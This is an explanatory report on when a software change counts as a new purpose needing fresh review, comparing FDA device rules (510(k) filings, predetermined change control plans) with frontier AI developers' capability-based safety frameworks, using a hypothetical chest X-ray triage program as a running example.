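# When a Capability Improvement Counts as a New Purpose and Needs Fresh Review

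## Purpose, performance and review: the background

Software makers keep changing their products after review. Most changes are small, but occasionally one goes so far that the old review no longer covers the product. The maker then needs a fresh review, meaning a new assessment of the changed product by a regulator or by the developer's own safety process. The event or measurement that makes a fresh review necessary is the trigger. Medical device regulators base their triggers mainly on what a product is for, while developers of the most capable AI models base theirs mainly on what a model can do.

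In August 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale qXR-PTX-PE, a program made by the Indian company Qure.ai that checks adults' chest X-rays for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (pleural effusion). When it suspects either, it flags the image so that a specialist can read it sooner. In the company's test for collapsed lungs, it caught 190 of 201 cases and wrongly flagged 15 of 412 scans that showed none. If Qure.ai retrained the program and it caught 198 of the 201, hospitals would have the same tool, working better. If the company then let the program tell doctors that a patient has a collapsed lung, the code might hardly change, but a tool that used to arrange the radiologist's queue would now be doing part of the radiologist's job.

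The other product is a general-purpose language model, a program that produces text and computer code in answer to almost any request. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, as the successor to September's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two new models as "a new standard for professional work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The release also improved cyber ability, including skill at finding flaws in other people's software. OpenAI did not need to announce a new purpose for this ability because many professionals look for software flaws.

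Gains of this kind can arrive without anyone aiming at them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe tests of a general-purpose model from the developer Anthropic. They had the model try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview managed it 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do so. Carlini and colleagues put the jump down to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Opus 4.6 served here as the baseline, the earlier version with which testers compare a changed product. (Mythos Preview was a new model and not an update to Opus 4.6, so the size of the jump is a poor guide to what a routine update does.)

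### Claims, ability and risk

A change to either product can alter what the maker says it is for, what it can do, and what harm it can cause. People easily confuse these three things, which causes much of the disagreement about fresh review.

Device regulation has established terms for what a maker says its product is for. The intended use is the product's general purpose, as shown by what its maker says and does; European law calls this the "intended purpose". The indications for use are narrower and cover the condition, patients and circumstances for which the maker offers the device. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) treats the indications as part of the intended use. (A 510(k) is the US filing in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.) For qXR-PTX-PE, the intended use is, roughly, putting urgent X-rays first.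 The indications specify that the patients are adults, the findings are the two named above, and nobody should base a clinical decision on the output alone.

A model's capability is what it can do when skilled people try to get its best performance, whatever its maker sells it for. The definition specifies skilled people because a model that fails at a task when a casual user asks may succeed once an expert gives it tools, better instructions and more attempts. Testers call this effort elicitation. If elicitation is weak, the result of a capability test depends as much on the testers as on the model.

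The FDA guidance follows an international standard in treating risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Both depend on who uses the product, what safeguards surround it and what happens when it is wrong, so neither can be determined from a test score alone.

Relabelling the X-ray program as a diagnostic tool would change the claim but not the program's ability. It would still miss 11 collapsed lungs in 201. Under the present label, a specialist still reads a missed scan in its ordinary turn, so the patient loses time, whereas under a diagnostic label the patient could be sent home. A claim can also change without affecting risk. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new", as Fortune (2026) reported. Ten weeks later, in November, the company's headline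 was professional work. Using that headline for the September model would not have made the model more capable or dangerous.

A device's abilities can change while the manufacturer's claims about it stay the same. In December 2024 the FDA published guidance, with hypothetical examples, on changes that it approves in advance; the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In one example, software monitors the heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it on more data. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. At this point the label has not changed, and if the alarm still sounds only at the onset of instability, the risk to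 patients has not changed either. The manufacturer then wants to add the prediction to the indications for use, and the FDA concludes that it must submit the device again to do so.

A developer can change a model's risk by altering its safeguards, without changing its capability or stated purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cybersecurity ability to cause serious damage. If Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards, the risk would rise even though the underlying capability would be the same and the product page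 could stay as it was.

### Three settings for review

Device regulators review a stated use. The manufacturer declares what the device is for and supplies evidence suited to that use. A new purpose matters so much to regulators because the old evidence may not support it. For its sorting program, Qure.ai reported how accurately the software classified scans and how quickly the flag reached the worklist (10 seconds on average). In January 2026 the FDA cleared a separate Qure.ai product, qXR-Detect, which marks suspicious regions on X-rays to help doctors read them. qXR-Detect does not make a diagnosis either, but it was cleared under a different regulation and with a different kind of evidence. Eighteen doctors read 301 cases with and without the software to test whether it improved their reading, which the speed of a flag could not show. With the software, their score for finding and locating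 abnormalities rose from 0.689 to 0.751, and their false positives fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image.

A model card is a short document, normally written by the developer, that gives a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Its content resembles that of a device label, but writing one is not a request for a regulator's clearance, and the card by itself does not stop anyone from releasing a changed model. AI developers also publish system cards, which are longer and broader safety reports released with major models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, safeguards, and capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also includes a change log.

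A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its strongest models for severe risks and acting on the results. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The most common dangers are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Under most of these policies, the product's advertised purpose plays little part in the assessment. On the day Brockman was stressing computer use, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover unknown security holes and develop new attacks on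 a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. One exception is the chip maker NVIDIA, which considers a model's intended use when determining its risk category. Developers also differ on what requires a model to be tested again.

### Where "new purpose" stops working

A new purpose is fairly easy to recognise in a product with a single intended use, because the written statement of its existing purpose is specific enough for a change to clearly contradict it. The indications for qXR-PTX-PE exclude use in children, use for findings other than the two named, and use to direct attention to a particular part of the image. A version that added any of these uses would contradict a specific clause, but an improvement in accuracy alone would not.

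The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes changes to a program's performance, its inputs, and its intended use. The paper was a proposal and never became a rule. Detecting more of the same breast lesions is a change in performance. Accepting images from another maker's scanner is a change in inputs. Turning a score that is "an aid in diagnosis" into a "definitive diagnosis" is a change in intended use, and so is extending a product for adults to children. The paper also uses four risk categories from an international forum of device regulators, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. For a critical condition, a program that goes from guiding a doctor's management of the patient to making the diagnosis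 moves from category III to category IV, the highest, even if its error rate stays the same.

Good performance doesn't exempt a new function from review either. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its manufacturer uses the same image database to train a function that detects collapsed lungs, and the new function is exactly as sensitive and specific as the old one. The manufacturer still needs a new submission, because nobody has reviewed the software for detecting collapsed lungs.

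Some cases are hard to classify even here. Ordinary retraining led the patient monitor to predict instability, which could be described as very early detection. The FDA paper acknowledges that its categories overlap and that a performance gain may affect the intended use. Still, the manufacturer and the regulator can refer to a written text when they disagree.

The stated purpose of a general-purpose model leaves very little to argue over. OpenAI presents GPT-6.2 Astra as its model "for your hardest projects" and the cheaper Sol as the one for everyday work. Hardly any skill falls outside those descriptions, so an update that made Astra far better at breaking into computers would still fit its stated purpose. If every newly possible task counted as a new purpose, nearly every update would need a fresh review, including those that only made the model better at spreadsheets. Neither approach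 gives much help in deciding where to spend reviewers' time.

A longer and more exact list of purposes would not fully solve this, because one skill can serve opposite purposes. Carlini and colleagues observe that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws. A defender and a criminal may ask for the same analysis of the same program. Testing the model cannot show whether the purpose is good, because that depends on the person asking.

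Developers can partly reintroduce purpose by controlling access. By November 2026 Anthropic was inviting organisations with beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, while everyone else could use the more restricted Fable (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI likewise planned to open GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. These arrangements look a little like indications for use, with approved users in place of a patient population. But Qure.ai chose two findings before testing for them, whereas Anthropic's testers found out what Mythos Preview could do to other people's software after the company had built it. A developer in that position can restrict only the abilities its tests have revealed.

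## How US device rules separate better performance from a new use

A manufacturer may need a fresh FDA review whether it gives a medical device a new use or only improves its performance. The difference matters less for whether the FDA sees the change than for which older device serves as the comparison and whether the manufacturer can use the 510(k) route.

### Two grounds for a new filing

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a US federal regulation, the manufacturer of a device already on sale must file a new 510(k) before making either of two kinds of change. One is a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design or material. The other is a "major change or modification in the intended use". The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it.

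An improvement can by itself require a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) states that a significant effect "could be positive or negative". A manufacturer that changes a device to significantly improve clinical outcomes will probably have to file, whatever the rest of its analysis shows. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must file even when its routine tests turn up nothing unexpected.

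An improvement can need fresh review, even though this can look like a penalty for making a product better. Until someone else has checked it, the improvement is only the manufacturer's own finding, and a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another.

The difficult words in the rule are "significantly" and "major". The FDA has acknowledged since 1997 that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret them differently, and it has not set a percentage threshold for either. Its guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach as long as it satisfies the regulation.

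### When new indications become a new intended use

A manufacturer that adds a disease or a group of patients to its device's label has changed the indications for use, and will probably have to file a new 510(k) under the FDA's general guidance on device changes. Changes elsewhere in the labeling can have the same effect. In one of the agency's examples, the directions for a device change from "use when symptoms occur" to "use once a day", whether or not the user has symptoms. The device is now meant for healthy people as well as patients, so it has a new population. A manufacturer can usually narrow the label without filing, for example by dropping one of three cleared indications.

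New indications do not always amount to a new intended use, and a new intended use has much heavier consequences. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), new indications create one only if they raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, so that comparing the device with its predicate (the already marketed device named in the 510(k)) is no longer very meaningful. This can happen when the new use introduces a danger that reviewers did not have to consider for the predicate, or makes a known danger much more likely or more severe.

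The FDA illustrates this with a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue. Its manufacturer wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The device would still destroy heart tissue, but the surgeon would have to create long lines of dead tissue in a maze-like pattern, with a greater risk of damaging the heart's electrical conduction and nearby structures. Only a study of patient outcomes could show whether the treatment worked. The agency considers this a new intended use. It also asks its reviewers to look closely at moves from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children and from hospital to home, though none of these is automatically a new use.

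Manufacturers often want to move from a general claim to a specific one, and in these cases it is especially hard to separate better performance from a new use. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) offers no "bright line rule" but ranks diagnostic claims by how specific they are. The most general claim is that a device measures or images something. More specific claims name a group of patients or a part of the body, then a clinical purpose such as screening, and finally an effect on patients' health, such as fewer deaths because of screening. Reviewers use this ranking together with criteria such as new risks, the effect on public health, existing medical knowledge, and whether the old measure of success still applies.

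Two FDA decisions concern ultrasound machines cleared for examining soft tissue. One manufacturer wanted to claim that its machine could distinguish small structures such as tendons and nerves. The FDA found this substantially equivalent, because the claim only described the finer detail that better technology could show. Another manufacturer wanted to claim that ultrasound could help tell benign breast lesions from malignant ones. The FDA refused, because doctors would then use the images to make decisions about cancer. A false negative could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy, which is a far greater risk than a false negative poses in general imaging.

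The FDA accepted a claim that a blood test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium linked to stomach ulcers, could be used in children, because doctors already knew a good deal about using the test at different ages. It refused a claim that a blood test for Factor VII, a clotting protein, could predict strokes. The existing test was for people with a rare deficiency, but the new claim would have extended it to large numbers of adults without symptoms and might have led to invasive follow-up tests.

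In an older case, surgeons used suction pumps to clear away tissue and fluid during operations. Manufacturers then proposed using the pumps to remove fat and reshape the body. This made suction the purpose of the operation, and the FDA ruled that the use was new.

Refusals of this kind are uncommon. The 1998 guidance reports that the FDA clears the vast majority of 510(k)s for specific indications. In 2014 the agency said new intended uses accounted for about 10% of its findings that a device was not substantially equivalent.

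### What happens when there is no predicate

A device with a new intended use has no suitable existing device to be compared with, so by law it goes automatically into class III, the most strictly regulated of the three device classes. The FDA explains that a manufacturer whose 510(k) is refused for weak data can file again with better data, but one refused for a new use has to take another route.

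For a high-risk device, that route is usually premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any older product. For a lower-risk device, it may be a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category in class I or II. Since 2012, manufacturers have been able to make that request directly, without first filing a 510(k) and having it rejected. These routes can be much more demanding than a 510(k). In 2014, the FDA's main device office was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k)s.

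Software that sorts X-rays got its own device category through the De Novo route. On February 13, 2018, FDA placed a program for radiological triage in class II, subject to special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device (FDA, 2020). Later manufacturers could then look for a predicate in that category.

### The software flowchart, question by question

For software, the FDA gives manufacturers four questions for deciding whether a change could affect safety or effectiveness enough to require a new 510(k). The manufacturer answers them in order, comparing the changed program with the version the FDA last cleared. The chart's outcomes are only probable, so "new 510(k)" means the manufacturer likely has to file. The general guidance has a separate chart for changes to the indications.

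Question 1 is whether the manufacturer made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device. A patch that only closes a security hole normally needs no filing. If a patch also slows an alarm, the manufacturer has to go on to the next question.

Question 2 is whether the change only returns the device to its cleared specification. In one example, laboratory software cuts off a specimen number at an invalid character, so "12345%678" becomes "12345" and a patient's results could end up in the wrong record. Although the consequences could be serious, the manufacturer can fix the bug without filing because the cleared specification already covered invalid characters. In another example, a laboratory analyser mixes up records because of a badly worded software requirement. Fixing that means changing the specification, so the manufacturer moves on to the next question.

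Question 3 concerns risk and has two parts. In the part on hazards, the manufacturer probably has to file if three conditions all hold:

- The change creates or alters a hazard, or a cause of one.
- The possible harm is at least serious, such as an injury that needs medical treatment.
- The cleared device does not already control that hazard effectively.

The manufacturer rates the harm before allowing for any safeguards. Because software tends to fail systematically, the manufacturer may be unable to estimate how often harm would occur, in which case the FDA wants it to go by severity alone. For example, a brain monitor's manufacturer adds a third calculated measure to the two already on the screen. A mistake in the new calculation could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the old device guards against that mistake, so the manufacturer files for review. Removing a measure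 that customers didn't use would create no new hazard.

The other part of question 3 covers safeguards against significant harm. For example, a surgical robot halts when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the manufacturer lets the instrument's tip travel further before the halt, it must file, even though its own analysis found the wider tolerance safe. If it only improves the movement calculation, so that the robot makes fewer needless halts but still respects the old limit, this question does not require a filing. Improvements to safeguards can also require one. If a manufacturer replaces an infusion pump's single alarm for blocked tubing with two that tell the user whether the blockage is upstream or downstream, the FDA requires a filing even though the new alarms are more helpful.

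Question 4 asks whether the change could significantly affect the clinical functions or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use. In two examples, manufacturers make a laboratory analyser process samples faster. One gains 20% by shortening a chemical reaction and has to file. The other gains 5% by moving samples to the testing area more quickly and does not have to file. The outcomes differ because shortening the reaction could change the test result and moving samples faster could not, regardless of the size of the gain.

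The FDA's example closest to AI is an algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The manufacturer enhances the algorithm in a way that affects its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and specificity (the share of normal cases it correctly leaves alone), and the change requires a new 510(k). The FDA does not give the size of the effect, and nothing in the example suggests that a small gain would be exempt.

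Even a manufacturer that gets through all four questions has to consider other factors. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may require a filing even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because a rewrite can affect performance indirectly. This factor is hard to apply to AI software because retraining can change every parameter of a neural network without changing the surrounding code, and a manufacturer could call that either routine maintenance or a new algorithm.

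### The letter to file

If the answers indicate that no filing is needed, the manufacturer writes down its reasoning and makes the change. This record is called a letter to file. The FDA does not see it before the changed device reaches patients, but an investigator can ask for it later.

The FDA expects the record to describe the change and the reason for it, compare the new version with the one last cleared, answer the relevant questions with evidence rather than just ticked boxes, and be signed. A change of material needs much more explanation than a new company logo. In a sample letter, a manufacturer of tubes for heart-bypass surgery loses its supply of coated guidewires and switches to uncoated ones. It notes that the tips of the old wires were already bare steel and had passed safety tests in contact with blood. It adds that it had previously sold a tube with a fully bare wire and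 that the steel had shown no problems with rust. It then ticks "letter to file".

The arrangement spares the FDA a flood of trivial submissions, but it leaves the first decision to the party that would bear the cost and delay of filing. A manufacturer that decides wrongly is selling a device without the clearance it needs, which is a real deterrent if anyone finds out. The letter also has to remain open to revision. When later testing contradicts its assumptions, the manufacturer should reassess the change. (Each comparison goes back to the last cleared version, so that a series of small changes cannot escape review just because every step was small.)

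### Three kinds of change for software that learns

If applied strictly, this scheme would require AI manufacturers to file for review frequently. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA expected many changes to AI software to involve retraining on new data or a different model architecture, and said such changes would need review under the software guidance. Until then, it had typically cleared "locked" programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The agency conceded that the traditional system was not designed for software that adapts.

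The paper divides changes to a device into changes in performance, inputs and intended use. One of its hypothetical examples is an app that analyses phone photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists. Retraining the app to be more sensitive and more specific changes its performance, and running it on two more models of phone changes its inputs. Offering a version that tells patients whether to see a dermatologist changes its intended use. The FDA proposed to allow the first two changes without another review if the manufacturer had described them, and the tests they must pass, in a plan approved beforehand. The patients' version brings risks that the plan had not covered, so the manufacturer might have to make a new submission. Such plans, called predetermined change control plans, are now central to the FDA's approach to AI devices. By July 2026, the list of radiology device types reproduced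 by CustomsMobile included one with that phrase in its name.

The paper is unclear about which changes count as "related to intended use". A footnote limits them to changes that stay within the use already authorised for the device or its category, so a change can be of this third kind without being a "major change" under the regulation. But the paper also includes the move to a "definitive diagnosis", which would be hard to fit within many existing authorisations. The FDA did set an outer limit, in that a plan for an app that helps manage the healing of scars could not cover diagnosing melanoma.

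### A chest X-ray program changes three times

Suppose the FDA has cleared an invented program, similar to qXR-PTX-PE, to move chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung to the front of the queue. Its sensitivity is 88% and its specificity 96%. A group of hospitals runs it on 10,000 scans, of which 200 show a collapsed lung.

The manufacturer first raises the sensitivity to 94%. It could retrain the program or lower the threshold at which the program flags a scan. Suppose lowering the threshold reduces specificity to 90%.

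| Version | Collapsed lungs flagged | Collapsed lungs missed | Other scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version, 88% sensitivity | 176 | 24 | 392 |
| Retrained, 94% sensitivity | 188 | 12 | 392 |
| Lower threshold, 94% sensitivity | 188 | 12 | 980 |

Retraining halves the number of missed cases without adding false flags. Lowering the threshold gives the same sensitivity but increases the priority queue from 568 scans to 1,168, so a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind many more false alarms. An advertisement that gave only the sensitivity would make the two versions look equally good.

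In either version the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k). It made the change in order to catch more collapsed lungs, and if that improvement is significant, the intention is enough. The question about clinical performance leads to the same place, since the heart-rhythm example is very close. The manufacturer might reply that a miss costs the patient only time. That reply is weak, because saving time is the reason the program exists. The intended use has not changed, however, so the manufacturer can name its own cleared version as the predicate and supply the same kind of evidence as before. (There is a curious exception. If the cleared specification had promised 94% and a bug had cut it to 88%, fixing the bug would normally need no filing. And an approved change plan could cover the retraining.)

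Next the manufacturer lets the retrained program accept images from another brand of X-ray machine. Its purpose stays the same, but the FDA wants a risk assessment for certain label changes, including compatibility with other equipment. The manufacturer has to consider how the new machines differ from those on the cleared label and how much the device depends on them. This program depends on them entirely, since the X-ray image is its only input. If its sensitivity were 94% on the old brand and 85% on the new one, hospitals with the new machines would get a worse product than the one the FDA first reviewed.

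So the manufacturer would again probably need a new 510(k), particularly if the cleared label names the compatible brands. A letter to file is defensible if the label already covers any machine that meets a stated standard and if tests on the new brand show the same accuracy. In a comparable FDA example, a patient monitor needs new software to recognise the latest version of an oxygen sensor. The sensor acquires and processes its data as before, so the manufacturer only documents the change.

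Finally, the program stops sorting scans and instead gives the doctor a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Its sensitivity and specificity stay at 94% and 96%. Among the 10,000 scans, it flags 580, of which 188 show a collapsed lung and 392 do not. When the program only sorted scans, a false flag did little more than make a radiologist read one scan early. Now each false flag is a wrong diagnosis, and about two in three flags are false.

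This change meets the intended-use ground. Under 21 CFR 892.2080, as FindLaw reproduces it, triage software helps prioritise images and notifies clinicians about urgent ones, but does not direct their attention to a specific location in the image. Individual products can do even less. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which looks for the same two findings as qXR-PTX-PE, makes its results available for ordering the worklist but does not alert a specialist, according to Innolitics's device database. Diagnosis is clearly outside this category, so the manufacturer must make a new submission and cannot use its triage software as the predicate.

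How hard the submission will be depends on the new claim. If the program helps a doctor find and diagnose a collapsed lung, the manufacturer can look for a predicate under 21 CFR 892.2090, the category for computer-assisted detection and diagnosis. A separate category for diagnostic software covers lesions suspicious of cancer, so it does not include a collapsed lung. If the program makes the diagnosis without a doctor, the manufacturer may find no predicate and need a De Novo request or premarket approval. *From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter on US radiology regulation, describes most of the detection and diagnosis programs the FDA has authorised as decision support rather than primary diagnostic tools.

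The class assigned to a type of device can also change. Software that marks suspicious areas for a doctor to inspect is a "medical image analyzer". Analyzers for lung nodules on X-rays were in class III until January 2020, when FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved them to class II, where a 510(k) is enough. A company whose software went from sorting such X-rays to marking nodules on them would have faced a much heavier review before that date than after it.

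### When accuracy changes how doctors work

In the X-ray example, better performance and a new use are easy to separate because the manufacturer announces each change. Suppose the manufacturer stops after the retraining and keeps the program as a sorting tool. The label still requires a radiologist to read every scan. But the radiologists notice that the program rarely misses anything, and some begin to trust it when it leaves a scan unflagged.

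On the figures above, one in 393 unflagged scans showed a collapsed lung before retraining, and one in 785 does now, so a busy doctor might well think the risk acceptable. In an emergency department where 20% of scans show a collapsed lung, the retrained program would have the same sensitivity and specificity, but one in 65 unflagged scans would show a collapsed lung. Whether anyone can safely rely on the output alone also depends on the patients and on what happens after a miss, which the manufacturer never had to study for a sorting tool.

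The FDA's scheme handles this badly. The agency reviews the gain in accuracy as an improvement in sorting, using evidence about sorting. Reliance on the output raises the different question of what happens to a patient whose scan nobody reads. In a 510(k), though, the FDA determines the intended use from the proposed label, and this label has not changed. The agency can still attach limitations to a clearance if it expects a harmful use outside the label, and for a device already on sale it may consider other evidence of the manufacturer's intent, such as how the company promotes it. But a habit that doctors develop by themselves is not a change made by the manufacturer, and none of the four software questions would detect it.

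Manufacturers can also openly propose and test a new use that higher accuracy makes possible. In the 2019 paper, retraining makes the FDA's hypothetical feeding-tube program accurate enough to alert nurses directly in high-confidence cases, while the scan is still in the radiologist's queue. The FDA treats this as a change in both performance and intended use. It would allow the change without another review because the manufacturer had agreed beforehand on the accuracy the program must reach and how to validate the high-confidence cases.

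The best guide in such cases is probably the decision that the output now informs, as in the two ultrasound rulings. This works well when a nurse starts to act on an alert or a surgeon starts to act on a diagnosis, but less well when the change is gradual. For example, a radiologist who used to spend a minute on each unflagged scan and now spends ten seconds is still reading every one, as the label requires.

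## Changes approved in advance, in US device rules and the European AI Act

A manufacturer that improves its AI software every few months will struggle to file a new 510(k) each time. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that the median 510(k) took 151 days among the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. At that rate, a company that filed for two retrainings a year, one after the other, would spend about ten months waiting. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) removes the wait for planned changes. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and the FDA decides on the list when it decides on the device.

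### What section 515C allows

Congress added section 515C (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code) to the US device statute in December 2022. Under it, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) for a change that is "consistent with" a plan the FDA has cleared. The same applies to high-risk devices that went through premarket approval, and the FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests.

The FDA may clear a plan in a 510(k) only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate. Because of the first requirement, a manufacturer cannot sell an inadequate device by promising to improve it. If a program catches 88% of collapsed lungs today and its plan aims for 94%, the FDA must still find it safe and effective at 88%.

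The statute also requires a manufacturer that names an improved device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, a competitor could rely on a version that the FDA had never examined. The rule also means that the competitor has to match the 88%, not the 94%. If the FDA later clears the improved version in a new 510(k), that version can serve as a predicate too.

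Plans are optional. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the guidance that the FDA reissued that August, agency staff pointed out that section 515C covers every type of device, not only software. A plan should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, since manufacturers can already make smaller changes and document them internally. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device without one.

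### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists what the manufacturer intends to change. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. For the X-ray program, an entry might propose retraining up to twice a year to raise sensitivity, using new scans of adults from the X-ray machines already listed on the label, with one version for all hospitals.

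The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, though it suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go. In practice, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

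- **Data:** where new cases come from, who decides the correct answer for each, and how the company keeps test cases away from its developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what starts a retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data over time.
- **Evaluation:** what the manufacturer measures, the pass marks, and the statistical tests.
- **Updates:** how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them, and how it watches for problems afterwards.

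The evaluation should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up over several updates. But a manufacturer that made only that comparison could give hospitals a version worse than the one they already had.

The last part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause problems together. Suppose one entry in the X-ray plan allows retraining and another allows a new brand of X-ray machine. Retraining mostly on images from the old brand may make the program better on those images but worse on images from the new brand. The FDA also wants the assessment to cover effects on the rest of the device, including any hardware that the software controls.

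### Which changes the FDA accepts

As the 2019 discussion paper proposed, a plan can cover better performance and new inputs, including, within limits, a new kind of data such as the patient's age. A plan can also cover certain changes in use, such as use in a subgroup of the patients the device already covers, if the manufacturer has since gathered enough data on that subgroup.

Whether the plan lists a change can matter more than what kind of change it is. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining on patients with a particular disorder. The manufacturer retrains the software, meets the criteria and releases the update without a new submission. In another example, software helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder in adults and children. The manufacturer retrains it and wants to claim better performance in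 some of the children the label already covers. The plan does not mention this, so the FDA requires a new submission.

No plan may take a device outside its intended use, and the device should generally also stay within its indications for use. The FDA may allow small exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device in the indications.

The legal reason for the limit is that a new intended use would end the substantial equivalence that section 515C requires. The practical reason is that the FDA believes most changes to the indications would be "difficult for FDA to assess prospectively". A pass mark is useful when everyone knows what the test should measure, and a new use often changes what it should measure. If a skin-lesion app started to advise patients directly, accuracy on photographs would still matter, but so would what patients do after a reassuring answer, which the original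 tests did not examine.

This is narrower than the FDA's 2019 proposal, under which a plan could have allowed feeding-tube software to start alerting nurses directly. The current guidance uses the same hypothetical software, but the plan there covers only higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) includes "slight adaptations in the intended use" among the acceptable changes. In the FDA's terms, these are adaptations within the intended use.

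### A retraining with two pass marks

Suppose the hypothetical X-ray program from the previous section, which the FDA cleared at 88% sensitivity and 96% specificity, has a plan that allows retraining. The manufacturer sets aside 2,000 scans from several hospitals and does not let its developers see them. Of these, 500 show a collapsed lung and 1,500 do not.

A test on a limited number of scans only estimates how the program will perform, so the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 90% for sensitivity and at least 94% for specificity. (These numbers are invented. The FDA does not publish standard pass marks, so each manufacturer must propose and justify its own.) The manufacturer produces two candidate updates.

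| Update | Measure | Correct results | Lower end of interval | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sensitivity | 470 of 500 (94%) | 91.6% | 90% | Pass |
| A | Specificity | 1,440 of 1,500 (96%) | 94.9% | 94% | Pass |
| B | Sensitivity | 480 of 500 (96%) | 93.9% | 90% | Pass |
| B | Specificity | 1,410 of 1,500 (94%) | 92.7% | 94% | Fail |

Update A meets both marks. The manufacturer records the results in its quality system, puts the new performance figures on the label, tells users what has changed and releases the update. It does not file a new 510(k), and the FDA does not check the results before hospitals start using the new version.

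Update B misses one mark, so the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the update under the plan. Some hospitals might have preferred B. In 10,000 scans, 200 of which show a collapsed lung, it would flag 192 of the 200, compared with 176 for the cleared version, but it would also raise 196 more false flags. The manufacturer agreed to both marks in advance and cannot decide afterward that a gain on one makes up for a loss on the other. It can train another version, or it can submit B in an ordinary 510(k) and argue that the extra detections justify the extra false flags. The FDA does not treat that choice as a breach of the plan.

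Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that only an "unresolvable" failure rules out a change. If the manufacturer investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the specifics of the plan, perhaps a computer fault that corrupted some of the test images, it may test again. The exception is sensible, but a company under pressure could apply it too loosely. A poor update with a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The FDA also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it.

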